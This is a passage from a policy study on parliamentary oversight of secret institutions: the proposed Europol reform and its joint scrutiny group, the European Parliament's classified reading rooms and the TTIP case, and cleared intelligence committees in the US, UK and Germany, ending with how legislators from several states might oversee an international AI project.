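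Europol would also receive more data. States must currently send it the information that is "necessary". Bellaert notes that, for a new cross-checking service, they would have to supply any data relating to the crimes within Europol's competence. The draft keeps the older wording elsewhere, so it is uncertain how much they would have to send. Europol could also exchange personal data with private companies on every crime in its remit. The 2022 rules limit such exchanges to terrorism, extremism and online child sexual abuse material. *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, calls the access to personal data unprecedented.

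The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal, examined a draft in April 2026. Its opinion, which the Commission published with the proposal, was positive with reservations. The board found that the draft did not sufficiently analyse the effects on fundamental rights, data protection and cybersecurity, and it asked why Europol needed another reform so soon after 2022. It told the responsible department to revise the text.

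### Does accountability keep up?

Bellaert argues that the proposal expands Europol's powers without addressing the shortcomings in its accountability. The draft supports this argument in one respect, because Article 116 lists eleven kinds of document or information for the group but omits the annual reports of the data protection officer and the fundamental rights officer.

The group does hear from both officers. In November 2025 the data protection officer described a heavy workload and a growing number of mandatory consultations with the EDPS. Allaerts has reported at the group's meetings since his appointment in 2022, and was again positive about how Europol respected fundamental rights. An oral presentation is a poor substitute for a report, because the speaker chooses what to mention and members cannot prepare questions on the rest. The group could request the reports under Article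 116(7), but Europol would then apply the public access law and might refuse. Bellaert proposes sending them in confidence, which would require adding one line to the list.

Bellaert is also right that the group would gain no power to punish. Under Article 76 the Management Board could dismiss the Executive Director only on a proposal from the Commission and by a two-thirds majority.

The draft would make some changes for parliamentarians, contrary to the claim that it makes none. The European Parliament would gain a non-voting member on the Management Board, who could hear discussions that the group's two observers miss, since the observers would be invited to only two ordinary meetings a year. Article 117 also mentions the group alongside Parliament in the rule on sensitive non-classified information. This looks like a small improvement, since Europol's description of the present Article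 52 mentions only Parliament. However, access would still depend on a request from Parliament, and the rule on classified information still mentions only Parliament.

However, Parliament could lose its hearing of the future director. Politis' *Europol*, another article in the same newspaper, reports that in 2026 Parliament's civil liberties committee questioned Ebner, whom the member states' ambassadors had selected for the post, before giving a non-binding opinion. Article 76 of the draft has the Management Board appoint the director from a list supplied by the Commission and provides for no such hearing. On this point, the proposal would weaken parliamentary scrutiny.

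The draft may also contain an error in a cross-reference. Europol must consult the group about its multiannual plans, and Article 73 requires the Management Board to justify thoroughly why it disregards matters that the group has raised. But the article refers to the clause on discussing the group's written questions at board meetings, not to the clause on consultation. If this wording stays in the law, the board could argue that it need not explain to the group why it ignored its views on the plans.

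The draft's chapter on joint parliamentary scrutiny has only two articles, and neither mentions the Consultative Forum. Legislators who want to keep the forum should make sure that its legal basis remains somewhere in the final text.

### The case for a limited role

The group's modest powers have a serious defence. Under the Regulation, the group's role is to monitor Europol politically, which means judging the agency's priorities, budget and effect on people's rights. It was never meant to direct investigations. National police forces run those, and their own governments and parliaments can hold them to account. De Bolle told the group in 2019 that Europol processes data in line with the member states' instructions and does not become the owner of the information.

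Operational control would also be dangerous. If more than a hundred politicians had access to live case files, one of them could leak an informant's name or warn a suspect. Some might try to steer an investigation towards an opponent or away from an ally. The EDPS can examine personal data without these political temptations, and the group can question the EDPS afterwards.

This is a good argument against giving the group case files, but a much weaker one for withholding the two officers' annual reports, which could leave out operational details. It also does not justify denying even a small, well-vetted subgroup access to classified information about Europol's general conduct.

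The proposal also makes the division of labour harder to maintain. Staff in the new support offices would act under the responsibility of both Europol and the host state, and the Management Board would decide how to divide that responsibility. If an operation went wrong, a national minister could blame Europol before parliament, while Europol's director could blame the host state before the JPSG. The national parliament and the JPSG would need to compare these answers, but secrecy rules might prevent them.

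### The debate since September 2026

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, and it was still under discussion when the group held its 19th meeting, in Brussels in November 2026. The Cypriot member Christos Christofidis objected to a provision that would let Europol process data on people outside the predefined categories. According to Politis, he was concerned that Europol could store data on people with no documented connection to crime unless the law required a clear link to a specific investigation, fixed criteria and a maximum storage period. The EDPS had raised similar concerns in August. Another Cypriot member, Prodromos Alambritis, questioned the exchange of personal data with Turkey. He cited a Commission report which found that Turkey's data protection rules still fall short of EU standards.

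Some members of the European Parliament had already called for a pause in Europol's expansion after journalists revealed details of its undeclared network, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over shadow IT*. The German MEP Birgit Sippel demanded genuine parliamentary oversight and full disclosure before any talks on a larger mandate. Ebner himself told the civil liberties committee that wider powers must come with more supervision and accountability. Parliament can hold him to that by amending Article 116 to include the officers' reports and Article 76 to restore the hearing he had to attend.

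## Reading classified documents in a secure room: the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament can expose an evasive answer in a public hearing, but they cannot see the classified document behind it there. Parliament therefore has a secure reading room, which is guarded and where authorised people can read classified documents under restrictions on notes and copies. The room is mainly for secrets held by the Commission and the Council. Article 52 of the Europol Regulation governs access to Europol's own files, but Parliament's agreement with the Council also covers Council documents about agencies that Parliament helps to scrutinise.

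### From request to reading

Under the agreement that the European Parliament (2026) approved in March 2026, a request to the Commission for a classified document must come from Parliament's President, one of its two leadership bodies (the Bureau and the Conference of Presidents), the chair of a committee concerned, or the head of a Parliament delegation at an international conference. An ordinary member who suspects that something is wrong must therefore first persuade one of them, such as a committee chair, who may belong to a rival party.

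The request must state which categories of people would read the document. The chair and the responsible commissioner then agree on who will read it and where, either in the secure area or at a closed meeting. The readers can be the President alone, a leadership body, the committee's chair and rapporteur (the member who drafts its position), the whole committee, or all members of Parliament.

If Parliament and the Commission disagree about the grade or the arrangements, the dispute goes to their presidents. If that fails, Parliament's President can set a deadline for the Commission to give its final position in writing. Parliament reserves the right to seek redress after that. A written refusal is worth insisting on because it gives a court a dated position to examine. This procedure does not help with documents from a member state or another outside supplier, where originator control applies.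 The agreement also excludes ongoing competition and infringement cases, and information about protecting the EU's financial interests.

### Which members need clearance

Members, like other readers, need no clearance to read RESTRICTED documents. To read SECRET documents, they must be vetted or have access because of the office they hold. TOP SECRET documents require special arrangements each time.

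Under the 2010 *Framework Agreement on relations between the European Parliament and the European Commission*, a member without clearance could read CONFIDENTIEL documents after signing a declaration not to reveal them. Under the 2026 agreement, a declaration is enough only if the member's home country provides neither vetting nor access by virtue of office. Even then, Parliament's President decides whether to grant access, and cannot do so if a national security authority has advised against it.

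This leaves members from countries that do vet politicians worse off. They must wait for their national authority, and a slow one could keep them out of the reading room until after the vote. The 2010 agreement provided for arrangements to obtain the national authorities' help as quickly as possible, but the new text omits this. When Parliament approved the new agreement, it listed eleven improvements and did not mention the tighter rule. The rule can be defended on the grounds that whoever holds the secrets has more reason to trust a reader who has been vetted than one who has only signed a declaration.

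The new agreement is less strict about RESTRICTED and sensitive non-classified information, which may now circulate inside Parliament among members and staff who have a need to know and have had a security briefing. In 2010, the Commission had to consent before anyone outside the agreed audience received it.

The agreement gives cleared staff of Parliament's secretariat and political groups, and national experts on secondment, access to information classified above RESTRICTED if it is strictly necessary for their work. It does not list Members' personal assistants or outside specialists.

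### Inside the room and afterwards

The Council of the EU's *Rules governing the treatment of confidential information by the European Parliament* (2013) reproduces Parliament's internal rules, which set out the routine in detail. A member applies in advance to the Classified Information Unit, which checks the member's identity and right to see the document. Normally one person reads at a time, with an official in the room. The rules forbid notes, copies, photographs, phones and any other contact with the outside. Before the member leaves, the official checks that the document is present, intact and complete.

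These conditions make leaks less likely, but they make a long technical text hard to understand. A member cannot look up a term, compare the document with last year's version at home, or read it beside a colleague who knows the subject better. Members can discuss the document together in a closed committee meeting, but officials hand out numbered copies and collect them at the end, nobody may take notes from them, and the minutes leave out the discussion.

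Afterwards the member may not reveal the contents to anyone outside the agreed audience. Under the 2014 agreement with the Council, Parliament may use the information only for the purpose for which access was granted, and may not pass it to another EU body or a member state without the Council's written consent. Members who break the rules face penalties under Parliament's Rules of Procedure. A member can still vote, argue for a position and cite public sources. Annex II of the framework agreement, which governs confidential information, does not define how vague a remark must be to be safe, so a cautious member will say less than the rules allow.

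In 2017 Parliament closed one possible way around these procedures. The *EP Rules of Procedure, Rules 5(5) and 210a* (2017) make members' access to confidential information subject to Parliament's agreements with the other institutions and the internal rules that implement them.

### The agreements compared

| | Commission, 2010 | Council, 2014 | Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | President, leadership bodies, committee chairs, heads of some delegations | President, leadership bodies, committee chairs, rapporteurs | As in 2010 |
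| CONFIDENTIEL without clearance | After signing a declaration | Possible after signing a declaration | Only if the home country offers no vetting or access by office |
| Doubts about the grade | Talks, then the two presidents, then a written final position | No detailed procedure | As in 2010 |

The agreement with the Council is wider on one point, because it lets rapporteurs request information themselves. According to the European Parliament's (2014) summary, the Council must share classified information when EU law requires it and can otherwise decide whether to do so. Parliament regretted that the agreement had no detailed procedure for handling doubts about a document's classification level. The omission matters because a document classified too highly has to be read in the secure room, and fewer people can see it.

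In February 2012, negotiators settled the text of an agreement on Parliament's access to the Council's classified information, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the Council* (2012). The agreement took effect only in April 2014, after the Council had found that Parliament protected such information to an equivalent standard, as the Council's *Determination of equivalence pursuant to Article 8(3) of the Interinstitutional Agreement* records.

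That agreement does not cover foreign and defence policy, which still falls under a much narrower one from November 2002. Parliament's President or the chair of its foreign affairs committee requests the information, and the most sensitive material goes to the President and a special committee of five members. They may consult documents on the Council's premises, in a room run by the institution they are scrutinising.

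The Council of the EU's *Draft Arrangement between the European Parliament, the Council and the High Representative* (2023) describes the 2002 agreement as outdated. Member states approved a mandate to negotiate a replacement in December 2012, but the talks stopped in 2014 while governments checked how Parliament was applying the other agreement. The Council agreed to resume in April 2019, and Parliament sent its position in July 2021. In 2024 the journalist Alexander Fanta asked Parliament for its papers on the negotiations. Parliament withheld five documents on the ground that disclosure would expose it to pressure to change its position (Fanta, *Draft agreement on access to classified information*, 2024). Fanta replied that the negotiations appeared to have been stalled for years.

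The Commission agreement has moved faster. Parliament approved the revision by 446 votes to 100, with 72 abstentions, and the two presidents signed it on 28 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership* (2026). It may still face a legal challenge. In a draft letter prepared in February 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) listed the transfer of classified information to Parliament among the problems in the text and reserved the right to go to court. The Council also wrote that it expected Annex II to follow Parliament's internal security rules, but cited a 2011 version even though Parliament had adopted new rules in 2013. Anyone relying on those rules should check which version applies and whether Parliament has adapted it to the stricter clearance requirement.

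### The TTIP reading rooms

The best-known test of secure reading was the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement that the EU and the United States negotiated from 2013 until the talks stalled in 2016. TTIP needed Parliament's consent to take effect. The European Parliament and the European Commission had agreed in 2010 that, for such agreements, Parliament would receive the same information as the Council, including draft negotiating texts. Parliament would also receive papers from the other side if their originator consented. The information would normally go through the responsible committee.

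At first only a small group of members, mostly from the trade committee, could read the restricted papers. In November 2014 the Commission promised to extend access to all members. Access to the most sensitive papers followed in December 2015, when Parliament and the Commission agreed that all 751 members could read every category of confidential TTIP document, including the consolidated texts, which set the European and American positions side by side. Members of national parliaments gained access to reading rooms in their own capitals. In Berlin, members of the Bundestag could read the texts at the economics ministry from February 2016.

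Access widened amid large public protests and after O'Reilly, the Ombudsman, investigated the secrecy of the talks. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that outside pressure did more to widen access than anything members had read in the secure room.

The British Green member Molly Scott Cato described a visit in the Guardian in February 2015. Before reading the papers, she had to sign a long undertaking and agree not to share their contents with the people she represented. She still argued publicly that the deal served corporations rather than citizens, but she could not quote the papers to support her view. The Commission, by contrast, could publish any of its own texts that helped its case.

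In May 2016 Greenpeace published a large part of the consolidated text, so the public could read what members had been unable to quote. But a leak does not declassify a document, so a member who has read the original must still be careful about confirming that a leaked copy is genuine. The 2026 agreement partly remedies this. If an internal Commission document that Parliament has not received circulates outside the institutions, Parliament's President may ask for it and give it to any member who wants it.

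### The public's right, and the In 't Veld cases

Curtin and Eckes distinguish the privileged access of parliaments and courts from public access. Parliament's privileged access can extend to documents that remain secret, but those who read them must not disclose what they say. Under the EU's 2001 regulation on public access, any citizen or resident may ask for a document and may talk about whatever the institution releases. An institution can refuse a request to protect international relations or legal advice, among other reasons.

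Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch member who later commented on the bank-data report that the Ombudsman could not read, used the public's right of access to documents instead. In 2009 she asked the Council for its legal service's opinion on opening talks with the United States about bank-messaging data. The Council released only part of it. The EU's General Court partly annulled its refusal to release the rest in 2012, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Council's appeal in July 2014.

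Under these judgments, a document is not exempt simply because it concerns international negotiations or contains legal advice. The institution must explain how disclosure could specifically and actually harm the protected interest, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. For legal advice, it must also consider whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. But the General Court accepted that the Council could withhold passages revealing what the EU wanted from the negotiations. If a court annuls a refusal, the institution must reconsider the request; the court does not publish the document itself.

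In 't Veld's other case concerned the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), an international agreement on enforcing intellectual property rights. In March 2013 the General Court annulled some of the Commission's refusals but upheld most, accepting that negotiators need some confidentiality to trust each other. Under these cases, a requester has a good chance of obtaining legal analysis but a poor chance of obtaining bargaining positions while talks continue.

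The courts decided the In 't Veld cases under the regulation that applies to everyone, so being a member of Parliament gave In 't Veld no stronger claim than any other citizen. Curtin and Eckes mention the litigation as a challenge over Parliament's privileged access, but it did not settle what Parliament may read in its secure room. A member who wants to use a document in public should therefore consider making a public request as well as a privileged one, even though the public request may produce only extracts.

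### Is a secret useful to a member who cannot repeat it?

Some critics regard the reading room as a trap, because a member who has read a damaging document can no longer raise it in public, while members who have not read it can repeat any rumour. The executive can also tell the press that Parliament has seen the text. Much of this criticism is fair, particularly where Parliament has no decision to make afterwards.

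Defenders reply that members can still vote on what they have read and ask about it in closed session. Parliament can block an agreement that needs its consent, as it did when it rejected the first bank-data agreement with the United States in February 2010 and ACTA in July 2012. But both votes followed intense public controversy, and the final ACTA text was public by then, so neither vote proves that confidential reading changed the outcome. It is also plausible that negotiators drop some clauses because they know members will read them, but outsiders cannot measure this effect.

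Closed-session questions are weaker than they sound because the minutes omit the discussion, so later members have no record of what an official promised. A classified list of these promises would help, much as a public register would help the JPSG.

On balance, the reading room is worth having when members can use it before a binding vote, and much less useful as a substitute for one. Before they go in, members can improve their position by asking the institution that holds the documents to agree on a short public statement, or to consider releasing particular passages afterwards. This is a realistic request because the Commission can consent to publication of its own documents.

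### Signs that the room is a formality

The dates are the easiest thing to check, and an overseer should record when the committee asked for a document, when it arrived and when the committee voted. The 2026 agreement requires the Commission to answer a committee's timely written request early enough for Parliament to take the answer into account in its position. If a document arrives two days before the vote, the Commission may have met a narrow reading of that duty, but the document may still be useless to someone who is not allowed to take notes.

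Parliament must record who reads classified documents. It could use this record to count how many committee members read a text before voting on it, without disclosing the contents. If only two or three did, the reading room did little to inform the vote. The count should include staff with security clearance, who can provide technical help that a member reading alone lacks.

Refusals are harder to trace because Annex II requires a record of who gained access but no register of failed requests. A formal dispute ends with a written position from the Commission, but an informal warning that a request would be unwelcome may leave no record. Parliament could publish the number of requests each year, the number refused or left unanswered, and the general reason for each refusal. If it cannot produce these figures even for its own leadership, nobody can tell whether the room holds the documents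 members needed or only those the executive was willing to show them.

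## Clearing a small committee of legislators to see secret operations

A member in the European Parliament's reading room sees one document at a time, after a formal request and usually alone. National parliaments that oversee intelligence services often give a few legislators much broader access. These legislators learn about secret operations routinely, have vetted staff and secure storage, and question the agency's head behind closed doors, on behalf of colleagues who are not allowed to do any of this. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany have such committees, but they differ over who picks the members, who employs the staff and who makes the final decision on publication.

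### How members get in

A government can vet legislators as it vets officials. Canada requires a Top Secret clearance from every member of its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians. Vetting reassures the intelligence services, but it has the executive investigate the legislators who should be scrutinising it, and a slow or unfavourable check can keep a critic off the committee.

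The American and German committees admit members because of the office they hold and vet only the staff. In Britain, the nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee come under the same section of the Official Secrets Act 1989 as intelligence officers, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). Members commit a crime if they disclose intelligence without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage.

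Without vetting, whoever appoints the members decides whom to trust. In Britain, the Prime Minister nominates the committee's members after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and the two Houses of Parliament appoint them. The members elect their own chair, and in 2020 they chose the Conservative Julian Lewis over the government's preferred candidate. His party then suspended him from its parliamentary group for several months. In the US House of Representatives, the Speaker appoints the committee's members. In January 2023 Speaker Kevin McCarthy refused to reappoint two prominent Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell. He said he was protecting the committee's integrity, and they called it political vengeance.

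In Germany, parliament as a whole makes the choice. The Bundestag's *Gesetz über die parlamentarische Kontrolle nachrichtendienstlicher Tätigkeit des Bundes* (2009), as amended in 2017, requires a candidate for the Parliamentary Oversight Panel to win the votes of a majority of all members of the Bundestag, not just of those present. In May 2026, three candidates fell short of the 316 votes needed. The two from the far-right AfD, the largest opposition party, received 162 and 167, and Clara Bünger of the Left received 250, according to ZDFheute's *AfD und Linke wieder nicht im Geheimdienst-Ausschuss vertreten*. Few of the AfD candidates' votes came from outside their party, while many of Bünger's did, probably including some from the governing coalition. Deutschlandfunk's *Überwachung der Geheimdienste* (2026) attributed earlier rejections partly to security concerns and mistrust.

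Three of the panel's nine seats are therefore vacant, and Konstantin von Notz of the Greens is its only opposition member. The panel can publish an assessment only if two-thirds of the members present agree. If the Bundestag had elected everyone on the parties' lists in its *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes (2025)*, the coalition would have held five of nine seats and needed at least one opposition vote to publish. With five of six, it can publish or block an assessment without any opposition votes. Bünger's complaint that the government is overseeing itself is only a slight exaggeration.

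The panel stays in office after an election until the new Bundestag has chosen a successor, which helps prevent gaps in oversight. British members, by contrast, lose their seats when Parliament dissolves, and Britain had no committee from 30 May to 16 December 2024.

### Powers on paper

| | US Senate committee | US House committee | British committee | German panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | Party leaders | The Speaker | Prime Minister nominates, Parliament appoints | Bundestag elects |
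| Who employs the core staff | Senate | House | Cabinet Office | Bundestag |
| Getting evidence | Subpoena | Subpoena | Legal right to information, which ministers may refuse; no power to summon witnesses | Files, premises and truthful answers, unless the government invokes a listed ground for refusal |
| Publishing secrets | Committee votes; if the President objects, the Senate can decide | Committee votes; if the President objects, the House can decide | Prime Minister can require removals | Two-thirds of members present, respecting secrecy rules |
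| The services' budget | Authorises spending, but other committees provide the money | As in the Senate | Examines spending | Advises on drafts; a separate confidential committee controls the money |

Exceptions weaken the German panel's rights, which otherwise look the strongest in Europe's larger parliaments. The panel may demand original files and enter any office of the three federal services at any time. But the government may refuse in order to protect access to intelligence, other people's privacy or the core of its own decision-making, if the responsible minister explains why. The duty to inform the panel covers only information that the services are free to pass on, so originator control applies here too. The law sensibly requires the government, if the panel asks, to take suitable steps to obtain permission to brief it.

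The Bundestag panel's rules of procedure also limit the government's discretion over what to report. Under these rules, every intelligence subject raised at the Chancellery's regular intelligence meeting counts as a matter of particular importance, which the government must report without being asked. An international committee could copy this by tying the duty to report to the agenda of the agency's leadership.

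Technical skill is a weaker point. The panel has a full-time Permanent Representative, appointed for five years, who investigates on its instructions and has the same rights of access to files and premises as the panel. By law, the Representative must be qualified to be a judge or a senior official in the non-technical civil service. Members may also name cleared staff from their party groups, who can read the files but normally cannot attend meetings. In the late 1990s, the US Senate committee set up a technical advisory group of outside scientists. The British committee reports that it cannot hire subject specialists with its current staffing.

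### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The fullest test of the model began in December 2007, when the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its officers interrogating two detainees. The agency offered the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence its written cables about the interrogations instead. Two committee staff members spent much of 2008 reading the cables, and what they found was worse than what the CIA had told the committee. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole detention and interrogation programme, which had run from 2001.

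The Senate committee wanted the documents in its own secure offices but settled for a building in Virginia that the CIA leased, where the agency ran the computers and promised the committee's staff a separate drive. The CIA supplied more than six million pages, at first without an index. CIA contractors read each document before the committee's staff could see it, partly to find anything the White House might want to withhold. The committee never received about 9,400 documents because the White House was considering whether to claim executive privilege over them.

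Republican staff left the study within months. The Attorney General had widened a criminal inquiry into some interrogations in August 2009, so CIA officers were unlikely to talk, and the Republicans thought a study without interviews would be unfair. The remaining staff relied on the documents and on transcripts of interviews that the CIA's inspector general and others had conducted earlier. The committee approved the report in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. The final version had more than 6,700 pages and about 38,000 footnotes. The CIA said the study cost over $40 million. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, replied that most of the money went to the building and the contractors, neither of which she had asked for.

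The dispute over the computers grew out of a set of internal CIA summaries known as the Panetta Review, after Leon Panetta, the director who had ordered them. Senate staff found them on the system in 2010 with the CIA's own search tool. That year they also noticed that about 920 documents had disappeared from their drive, and the CIA apologised. In June 2013 the CIA formally disputed much of the study. Feinstein said the CIA had admitted some of the same failings in the summaries, and her staff took a printed portion to the Senate for safekeeping. The CIA maintained that the staff had no right to the papers.

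In January 2014, CIA Director John Brennan told Feinstein that his staff had searched the committee's side of the network to find out how it had obtained the review. A CIA lawyer had also asked the Justice Department to consider whether Senate staff had broken the law. Feinstein made the search public in a speech that March, and Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate. In July, the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's drive, that CIA security staff had read some of its emails, and that the accusation against the Senate staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department did not prosecute anyone, and a board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline, saying the agreement about the computers had been unclear.

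In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 525 pages, together with dissenting views from Republican members and the CIA's response. The summary described interrogations far more brutal than the CIA had admitted. It counted 119 detainees, at least 26 of whom did not meet the agency's own standard for detention, and concluded that the harsh methods had not been an effective way of getting intelligence. The CIA conceded serious mismanagement but denied systematically misleading anyone, and maintained that detainees subjected to these methods had provided useful information. It is hard for outsiders to judge who is right about the methods' effectiveness, because the evidence for each claimed success is mostly in the unpublished part of the report.

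The full report is still classified. The published summary hides officers' names and the countries that hosted prisons, and refers to the prisons by colours. It was released after eight months of negotiation over these deletions. The committee could have voted to publish over the President's objection and taken the matter to the full Senate, but it asked the executive to declassify the text. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the full report, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it belonged to Congress and was outside the freedom of information law. Some agencies have since returned their copies to the Senate, though President Obama placed one among his presidential papers.

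A cleared committee did uncover what an agency had concealed from it, and in 2015 Congress passed a law restricting interrogators to methods in a published army manual. But the investigation took almost six years, with a determined chair and subpoena power in reserve, and an international committee will usually have neither. The easiest lesson to apply is that overseers should read the agency's files on equipment that they control, with an access log that the agency cannot change.

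### The British committee and the Cabinet Office

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has struggled to keep its office running. The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff, who are civil servants, even though the committee has overseen two parts of the Cabinet Office since 2013. The government and the committee agreed that year that this arrangement was untenable, but they did not end it. In May 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) complained publicly that the safeguards meant to protect its staff in the meantime had been "comprehensively dismantled". Andrew Defty, who studies intelligence oversight at the University of Lincoln, told The Record that the statement was extraordinary.

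Staffing and budget figures support the committee. In 2013 it was allocated 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million. By the 2024/25 financial year the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million, and the next year's budget was lower again. Meanwhile, the National Security Secretariat, one of the Cabinet Office units the committee scrutinises, grew from just over 100 staff to more than 233. The organisations the committee oversees now spend £3 billion a year more than in 2014. In its annual report, the committee admits that it was at times unable to perform its statutory functions.

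Ministers have since given way on the committee's funding. Officials confirmed 15 additional posts in writing in May 2025, but the committee was still waiting for the formal allocation when it finished its report. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer that the department had agreed to the increase (Jarvis 2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*). He also said that officials were working with the committee on its future "operating model", which leaves open whether it will get the independent office it voted for in March 2024. An independent office would probably require a change in the law. Asked in May whether the new money would cover legal advice from outside the government, Thomas-Symonds (2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*) declined to comment on how the committee spends its resources.

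The committee's remit is also out of date. A memorandum with the Prime Minister lists the organisations the committee oversees, and that list has not been revised since 2013, though ministers added the National Cyber Force by letter in 2020. From 2018 the government moved security work into ordinary departments such as business and education. The Investment Security Unit, which examines foreign takeovers, has moved into the Cabinet Office, but the Commons business committee still has to scrutinise it without routine access to classified papers. Jarvis says the memorandum is under review. An international committee's mandate should be defined by activity, because an agency can escape a list of units by reorganising.

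Publication is slow for a related reason. Agencies first check a draft for factual errors and then ask for deletions. If the committee rejects a request that an agency considers vital, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The report then goes to the Prime Minister, who can insist that the committee remove material that would harm the agencies' work. Asterisks mark every deletion, so readers know where something is missing. This procedure is reasonable if everyone acts quickly. The committee finished its Iran report in November 2023 and was still completing the checks in March 2025. An earlier report on Russian interference, due in March 2019, came out only in 2020. The Institute for Government tentatively attributes that delay to the report's conclusions rather than to any secrets in it.

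In 2026 Parliament reversed these roles by giving the committee the unusual job of judging the government's claims to secrecy. The House of Commons had demanded government papers concerning Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, and the committee was to consider sensitive passages. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) announced that it had agreed a procedure with the Cabinet Office and, on 5 March, had examined and approved the first proposed deletion. One decision is little evidence of the committee's independence.

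### Capture, silence and party politics

Critics of cleared committees say that the agency wins over its overseers. It supplies nearly all their information, and members who enjoy their access have a reason not to risk losing it. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that American voters rarely reward work on intelligence, so few legislators spend the years needed to master it. British agency heads often cite their oversight committee as part of their "licence to operate", and an agency that can point to its overseers' approval has an interest in keeping them friendly.

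Limits on how long members serve are the usual remedy for capture, but they drive out people who have learned the subject. The Senate abolished its eight-year limit in 2004. The CIA study suggests that staff who can read the underlying files do more to prevent capture than rotation does, since the committee turned against the agency's account because of the cables, not the briefings. Britain's committee has had more trouble getting evidence. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question officers who had been involved. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether ministers would let the committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence officials who mislead it. In reply, Jarvis defended the access that the 2013 law already provides.

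The second complaint is that legislators who are briefed must keep silent about what they learn. Until September 2006 the CIA briefed only the Senate committee's chair and vice-chair about its harsh interrogation methods, and the first briefing came after officers had already used them. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller was briefed on a secret surveillance programme on similar terms. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or colleagues. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe. Such briefings still allowed the administration to say later that it had informed Congress.

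Defenders answer that the silence imposed on members has limits. American legislators cannot be prosecuted for what they say in Congress, and Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read out parts of the secret Pentagon Papers in 1971. A chamber may still discipline its members, however. When the German panel publishes an assessment, any member may add a dissenting one. In October 2026 the panel used its power to comment on allegations against August Hanning, a former head of the foreign intelligence service, that had emerged in a federal criminal investigation, according to the Bundestag's *PKGr sieht Vorwürfe gegen Hanning mit „größter Besorgnis“* (2026). But a German member who loses the vote on publishing has no right to dissent publicly. Briefing two leaders without staff is the worst arrangement, and an international body should rule it out in its founding treaty.

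Party politics can spoil either result. In January 2018 Republicans on the House committee voted to release a classified memo accusing the FBI of misusing surveillance powers against a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The FBI objected that the memo left out important facts, but President Trump allowed its release and at first blocked the Democrats' reply. The Senate committee investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election and approved a final volume of almost 1,000 pages in 2020 with support from both parties. Its minority vice-chair and the majority party's narrow margin help, although the same rules did not stop the Republicans from leaving the CIA study. Reserving seats for the opposition is still better than Germany's system, in which each candidate must win over the government's supporters.

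The panel's three empty seats may soon matter more. The preprint *Germany's Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026) describes a bill, approved by the cabinet that summer, that would expand the German services' technical surveillance and use of AI. The panel would have to oversee how the services use these new powers.

### Seating legislators from several states

Each of these committees answers to one parliament and oversees the agencies of one government. If Europol's member states created a small cleared subgroup of the JPSG, each could vet its own legislators under national rules and accept the others' clearances, as already happens with EU officials. A state that admits legislators by virtue of their office would have to persuade the others that this is sufficient, or ask its legislators to accept vetting for this role.

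Mutual recognition of clearances does not work between rivals. If the United States and China both joined an international AI project, the Americans would distrust a holder of a Chinese clearance precisely because Beijing trusts that person, and the Chinese would view American clearances in the same way. The project's own security office could check committee members for undisclosed payments and train them to handle secrets, but it could not determine where their loyalties lie. Legislators from a one-party state also have little independence from their government, so a seat on the committee could give that government another way to get at the files.

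Rivals can still sit together in some cases. Governors from hostile states already do so on the IAEA's Board, where they receive confidential inspection reports and everyone understands that they represent their governments. A mixed committee of legislators could work on the same assumption if it received only information that every member state could safely let the others see, such as whether the project ran a required safety test and stopped work when the test failed. Members would not need the model weights for that. However, the most cautious state would set the limit for everyone, and the committee may learn least about the most dangerous work.

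States would also want to veto particular members, and the founding treaty should include a procedure for this. A starting point is the rule in IAEA safeguards agreements that a state may object to an inspector and the Agency then proposes another. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter can go to the Agency's Board. The rule has not stopped abuse. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the Agency's most experienced inspectors working there, and the Board could not make Iran take them back.

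A state that objects to a member of a legislative committee should have to give its reasons in confidence, within a fixed period of perhaps 30 days, to a small panel that does not include that state. The member's own parliament should choose any replacement from the same party, so that a veto cannot turn an opposition seat into a government one. The outgoing member should stay until the replacement is chosen, as in Germany. The committee should publish how many objections each state has made. These rules would not force a state to share secrets with someone it fears, but they would make it harder for a state to choose its overseers by vetoing the others.

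### Comparing notes between national committees

Where a joint committee is impossible, each state could rely on its own cleared legislators and let the committees exchange findings. Each committee would hold part of the evidence, and no foreign legislator would sit on it. Five European oversight bodies tried something like this and found that secrecy law barred them from discussing most of what mattered. The British political committee held bilateral discussions with its Australian and American counterparts between April 2023 and March 2025, but its report does not mention any exchange of classified findings.

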